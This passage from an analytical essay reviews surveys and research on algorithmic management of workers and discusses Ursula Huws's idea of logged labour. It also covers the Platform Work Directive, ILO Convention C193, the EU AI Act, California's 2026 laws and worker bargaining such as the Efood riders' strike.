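Two papers from 2026 analyse the same data in more detail. Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani (2026), in *Algorithmic management and working conditions in Europe*, look at individual practices and find that workers under algorithmic management generally have less autonomy, more stress and less freedom to take breaks. The links are strongest where software directs how people carry out tasks or how fast they work, and exposure to several practices tends to make the outcomes worse. This fits Huws's argument that standard tasks and recording reinforce each other.

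Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, find that some forms of platformisation are associated with less autonomy and more intense work, but almost only in Central and Eastern Europe. In Western countries, job quality is generally no better or worse. They argue that labour market institutions explain the difference. This is plausible, and a likely example is German works councils, which have limited what employers may monitor. But Eastern and Western countries also differ in their industries and in which jobs employers choose to automate, which could also explain the result.

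None of this work can show that the software causes the stress, because all of it relies on one survey in which each person was interviewed once. Employers may install tracking mainly in jobs that were already tightly supervised, in which case the lack of autonomy came first. The statistical controls only partly address this problem, because the occupational groups in the 2025 report are so broad that lorry drivers are grouped with assembly-line workers. The controls also leave out the type of contract, although the interviewers asked about it. This omission matters for the study of logged labour because a permanent contract might protect people who work under such systems. Following the same workers before and after their employer introduces a system would be much more informative.

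The national differences are evidence against one of the conclusions that Huws and colleagues drew in 2018. They found their four countries strikingly similar despite very different welfare systems, and thought national institutions were unlikely to be driving the spread of crowdwork. But in their own data, app use outside crowdwork was nearly three times as high in Sweden as in Germany. In AIM-WORK, algorithmic management varies more by country than by industry or firm size.

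## Software that manages workers, and the rules for it

Once an employer has a detailed record of work, software can act on it. Suppose a warehouse scanner shows that a worker was idle for 40 minutes over a week. A program can show the figure to a supervisor, draft a warning for the supervisor to sign, or cancel the worker's next shift without anyone having looked at the record.

Huws described the records and the platforms in 2016 but didn't use the term "algorithmic management". Research under that name was only beginning to form a distinct field. In *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, Konjen (2025) recalls that in 2017 many organisations were still reluctant to admit that they managed people this way. Uber was one of the first cases researchers studied closely.

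The later research focuses more on who or what made a decision, on what criteria, and whether the worker can contest it. For Huws, the main danger of recording was that managers could compare workers and raise their targets. Konjen adds that a score can mislead even when the data are accurate. Mentoring and informal leadership are hard to measure, so software tends to leave them out, and people who do a lot of either look less useful than they are.

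Huws's concept also covers self-recording and constant availability, which this research can easily miss. It includes a lecturer who logs her own hours and a shop assistant who keeps his phone on all Sunday in case a shift comes up, even if a human manager rather than an algorithm reads the log and sends the text message.

Huws has said little about AI itself. In her 2024 interview with Ling, she complained that people always use medicine to justify new technologies, and that her inbox was full of McKinsey emails about AI curing cancer or dementia. She was mocking the hype and made no forecast about AI managers.

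### What managers report

The best evidence from employers is *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), a survey for the OECD. Ipsos questioned mid-level managers at 6,047 firms in the United States, Japan, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between June and August 2024, according to *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026). Each manager answered for a workplace of 20 or more people.

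OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists the 15 uses of software that the survey asked about. Four instruct workers, for instance by allocating schedules or clients. Seven monitor workers, including their working time, location, fatigue and tone on calls. The other four set targets, reward good performance, sanction poor performance or maintain a leaderboard. None of the 15 measures whether workers have to stay available between shifts.

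Among American firms, 90% used at least one of these tools, compared with 79% of firms in the four European countries and 40% of Japanese firms. The definition is very broad and includes collecting data about workers without processing it, so software that only records working time would count. A firm also counts as an adopter however few of its workers the tool affects, which helps explain why these figures are so much higher than those in AIM-WORK, where employees answered for themselves.

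The American and European figures differ far more on particular uses, as Stan reports:

| Use of software | US firms | Firms in four European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% |
| Reward good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Show a performance leaderboard | about 50% | 7% |
| Track the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Monitor the content or tone of conversations | 55% | 6% |

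The OECD counts tools that partly automate a manager's task, so the 67% of American firms could include some whose software only recommends a warning, rather than punishing people on its own.

Stan's headline attributes the gap to the law, and the article says the OECD does too. But the OECD's brief lists regulation as only one possible reason, alongside the attitudes of firms and workers and the role of social dialogue (talks between employers and workers' representatives). The recent EU laws can't explain the gap, because the managers answered before the EU had adopted the Platform Work Directive and before the AI Act's duties applied. If law is the reason, it must be older law, such as data protection, limits on dismissal and the powers of works councils. Some of the gap may also come from how people answered. More than three-quarters of American managers reported ten or more of the 15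 uses, which is a lot even for a heavily digital economy.

Of the managers whose firms used the tools, 60% said their own decisions had improved, mostly because they had more information, could decide faster and had more autonomy. American managers commonly thought the software reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. Nearly two-thirds had at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they couldn't follow the software's logic. Managers have an interest in thinking that they decide well, so I would give more weight to these concerns than to their reports of better decisions.

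### The case for the tools

Employers defend management software partly on grounds of fairness. A supervisor may forgive a friend's lateness and punish someone else's, whereas a program applies the same rule to both. *Algorithmic management at work* (2023), from the European employers' federation BusinessEurope, also cites higher productivity, inclusiveness and job satisfaction. It urges caution about new EU legislation and proposes a code of ethical principles.

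Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) contrast similar claims with critics' view that automated control erodes trust and leads workers to do only the minimum. Both effects could occur in the same workplace. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, four in five workers who used AI in finance and manufacturing said it had improved their performance, and three in five said they enjoyed work more. But among workers who reported that AI was collecting data about them or their work, 62% in finance and 56% in manufacturing felt more pressure to perform.

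A lack of complaints does not show that the tools are fair either. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) attributes this finding to people reacting less emotionally to evaluation by AI than by a human. The paper warns of "silent exploitation", because resentment of a stingy boss normally puts some limit on what employers can get away with. It is uncertain whether people would stay this calm after several years in a job.

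AI can also assess parts of work that older software couldn't. Nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large American healthcare provider, have said that automated systems rated how they sounded when they talked to patients, according to Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings* (2026). Their account doesn't establish that a rating affected anyone's pay or job. If it is accurate, it fits Huws's argument that measurement is spreading into professional work.

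Konjen suggests using large language models to include peer feedback and the quality of communication in evaluations, because existing scores ignore them. This could extend the monitoring of workers, since software can only give a nurse credit for comforting a patient if something records the conversation.

Surveys define AI management loosely, so it is hard to say how common it is. Haaga-Helia, a Finnish university of applied sciences, found that 49% of Finnish knowledge workers and experts said they had encountered "AI-driven management" in their jobs. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports that 42% of small and medium-sized companies in an October 2026 EU survey said they used AI or algorithmic management. That figure combines AI with software that may not be AI, and the difference matters a good deal in law.

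### Huws's proposals

Huws wanted reforms that go well beyond rules for software. In her 2016 article, she argued that logged labour no longer matched welfare systems, labour and consumer regulation, or the way society organises time. She ended her *Jacobin* essay, as reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Logged Capitalism*, by asking whether to look back to the post-war model or consider "completely different ways of organizing work and welfare".

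In *Reinventing the Welfare State*, Huws (2020) proposes a universal basic income that is "genuinely redistributive" and a "new deal for labour", which includes legislation for universal workers' rights. She also wants a "digital welfare state", in which public bodies would take over the technology of online platforms and use it to expand public services and make them easier to reach.

The basic income would give a cleaner some money during the unpaid half-hour between jobs, whatever the app recorded. Rules on software mostly don't cover that unpaid time. But the basic income might also make it easier for employers to offer small amounts of work, since people could survive on fewer hours, so it needs the labour rights alongside it.

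Public platforms are a less certain remedy. A council could run an app that matches care workers with clients, and it might well treat the workers better than a private company would. But the app would still log visits, and the council would still face pressure to set a standard time for each. Huws's account of public services shows that public bodies can also manage by targets.

### Whom the new laws cover

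Legislators have mostly taken a narrower approach, regulating employment status, automated decisions and data. On paper, platform workers get the strongest protection, under the Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law. If the facts show that a platform controls the work, the directive presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. It also restricts the use of workers' data and requires human oversight. Workers can have automated decisions reviewed, and a human must make any decision to close an account.

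The directive covers only platform work, so a supermarket employee who gets shifts through an app has none of these protections. AIM-WORK found that this limit excludes nearly everyone whom employers manage digitally.

The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, adopted Convention C193 on 12 June 2026. The convention covers only platform work. It could apply worldwide, but it binds only countries that ratify it. Privacy International's *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy mean for workers* explains that platforms must tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or allocate work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of significant decisions, and for a review with human involvement if a platform withholds pay, suspends them or dismisses them. Privacy International considers some of the language on automated decisions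 vague. In *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, the group had asked for a public register listing every algorithm used to manage workers and how much weight each input carries.

The EU's AI Act does cover ordinary employees, but only when the software counts as AI. It classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to decide on promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate performance. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system. Workers seriously harmed by a decision can demand an explanation of the system's role in it. Minotakis and Faras, in *Nothing Is Inevitable But Class Struggle*, see these clauses as useful to unions but a weak guarantee on their own, because companies mostly assess their own compliance. The duties were originally due to apply from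 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, which for workplace systems would last until December 2027 at the latest.

The Act's definition of AI leaves a large gap. A program that sends a warning to anyone who scans fewer than 100 items an hour for three shifts in a row probably falls outside the Act, because it follows a rule that a manager wrote and infers nothing. A system that learns from past records which workers are likely to fall behind would be covered. The worker might get the same warning from either, and an employer who wants to avoid the Act has a reason to choose the cruder program.

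Stan writes that, according to the OECD, most of the tools in its survey aren't AI. In its brief, the OECD says only that they are "not necessarily AI-powered", so the share that uses AI is unknown. The EU's data protection law applies to both programs, because both use personal data, and it limits some fully automated decisions. But Aloisi and De Stefano point out that an employer can comply with it and still set unreasonable targets.

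California's new laws also cover ordinary employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed them in October 2026. According to Tech Times UK, they prevent employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. They also restrict surveillance in toilets and the use of AI to recognise workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. Employers must also give notice of mass lay-offs caused by AI.

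The law's effect depends largely on how the courts read "solely". It will change little if a manager can satisfy it by approving a recommendation after ten seconds. Another bill would have required employers to disclose that they use AI at work, but it failed in a legislative committee. Without disclosure, a worker may never learn that there was a recommendation to challenge.

The EU's proposed Quality Jobs Act could close some of these gaps. As of 30 November 2026 the Commission had not adopted it, though its executive vice-president, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped it would do so in early December. The act would then need the approval of the European Parliament and national governments. Aloisi and De Stefano want it to give workers the same rights whatever the technology, including independent human review, and to oblige employers to suspend harmful systems. They would also keep employers responsible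 for software they buy. Such a rule would apply equally to both warning letters.

It might not do much about constant availability. A 2019 EU directive already requires employers to give workers with unpredictable hours reasonable notice of shifts, and lets them refuse work assigned without that notice. The directive addresses the problem Huws described more directly than most of the newer rules on algorithms do, and it applies whether an app or a manager assigns the work.

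### Bargaining over software

Workers can also negotiate over a system before their employer installs it. The OECD tested this in a laboratory experiment with workers from three German manufacturing firms. Researchers altered a simulated algorithmic management system in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed the design. *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management* reports that they could agree on a version they thought would preserve the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

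Aloisi and De Stefano overstate the evidence when they describe this as a finding that consultation preserved the gains. The participants were judging a simulation, and the paper calls for tests with more people, industries and countries. German law also gives works councils a say over technology that monitors workers, so managers there have good reason to compromise.

Consultation elsewhere may be much more limited. In the OECD's manager survey, 63% of firms said they consulted workers or their representatives about these tools. But TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, notes in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that the consultations mainly involved managers.

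Riders at Efood, a Greek food delivery platform, won concessions by striking. Minotakis and Faras describe how Efood's algorithms assigned deliveries according to distance, traffic and past performance. The company had started riders on three- or six-month contracts, with an hourly wage and a bonus for each delivery. In 2021 it put new riders on variable pay based on their number of deliveries and customer ratings. That September, it messaged 150 of its more experienced riders to dismiss them immediately. Their older contracts guaranteed part of their monthly pay.

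After the riders went on strike, with support from many customers, Efood reversed the dismissals and made concessions on its algorithmic ranking. The riders also formed a union, which has since demanded access to the algorithm's parameters. Minotakis and Faras present the dispute as resistance to AI, but on their own evidence it was at least as much about contracts, since the riders Efood tried to dismiss were the ones with guaranteed pay. The strike got these riders reinstated, whereas a right to an explanation would only have told them why they had been dismissed.

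### Doubts about employee status

The usual remedy for platform workers is to make them employees, with a minimum wage and the other rights that follow. Huws told Ling that policymakers often push researchers to recommend this, but that platform workers are very ambivalent about it. She based this partly on conversations with a Brazilian colleague who had interviewed many of them. Some Marxist scholars attribute the ambivalence to "false consciousness", meaning that workers have absorbed their bosses' ideology. Huws finds this explanation inadequate. Black workers in Brazil, and black women in particular, have historical reasons to distrust people who promise them a place in the working class on the same terms as white men. For some, employee status may just mean bureaucratic management, which they depend on avoiding.

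This is awkward for the Platform Work Directive, whose best-known provision is the presumption of employment. It doesn't show that most riders would refuse a good contract, and the Efood riders went on strike when the company tried to get rid of people who had one. But a rider who wants to be free to log off may still want a union, and an explanation when the app locks her out. That favours rights that don't depend on employment status, such as the universal workers' rights Huws proposed in 2020. C193 partly provides these by protecting collective bargaining however a country classifies the worker.
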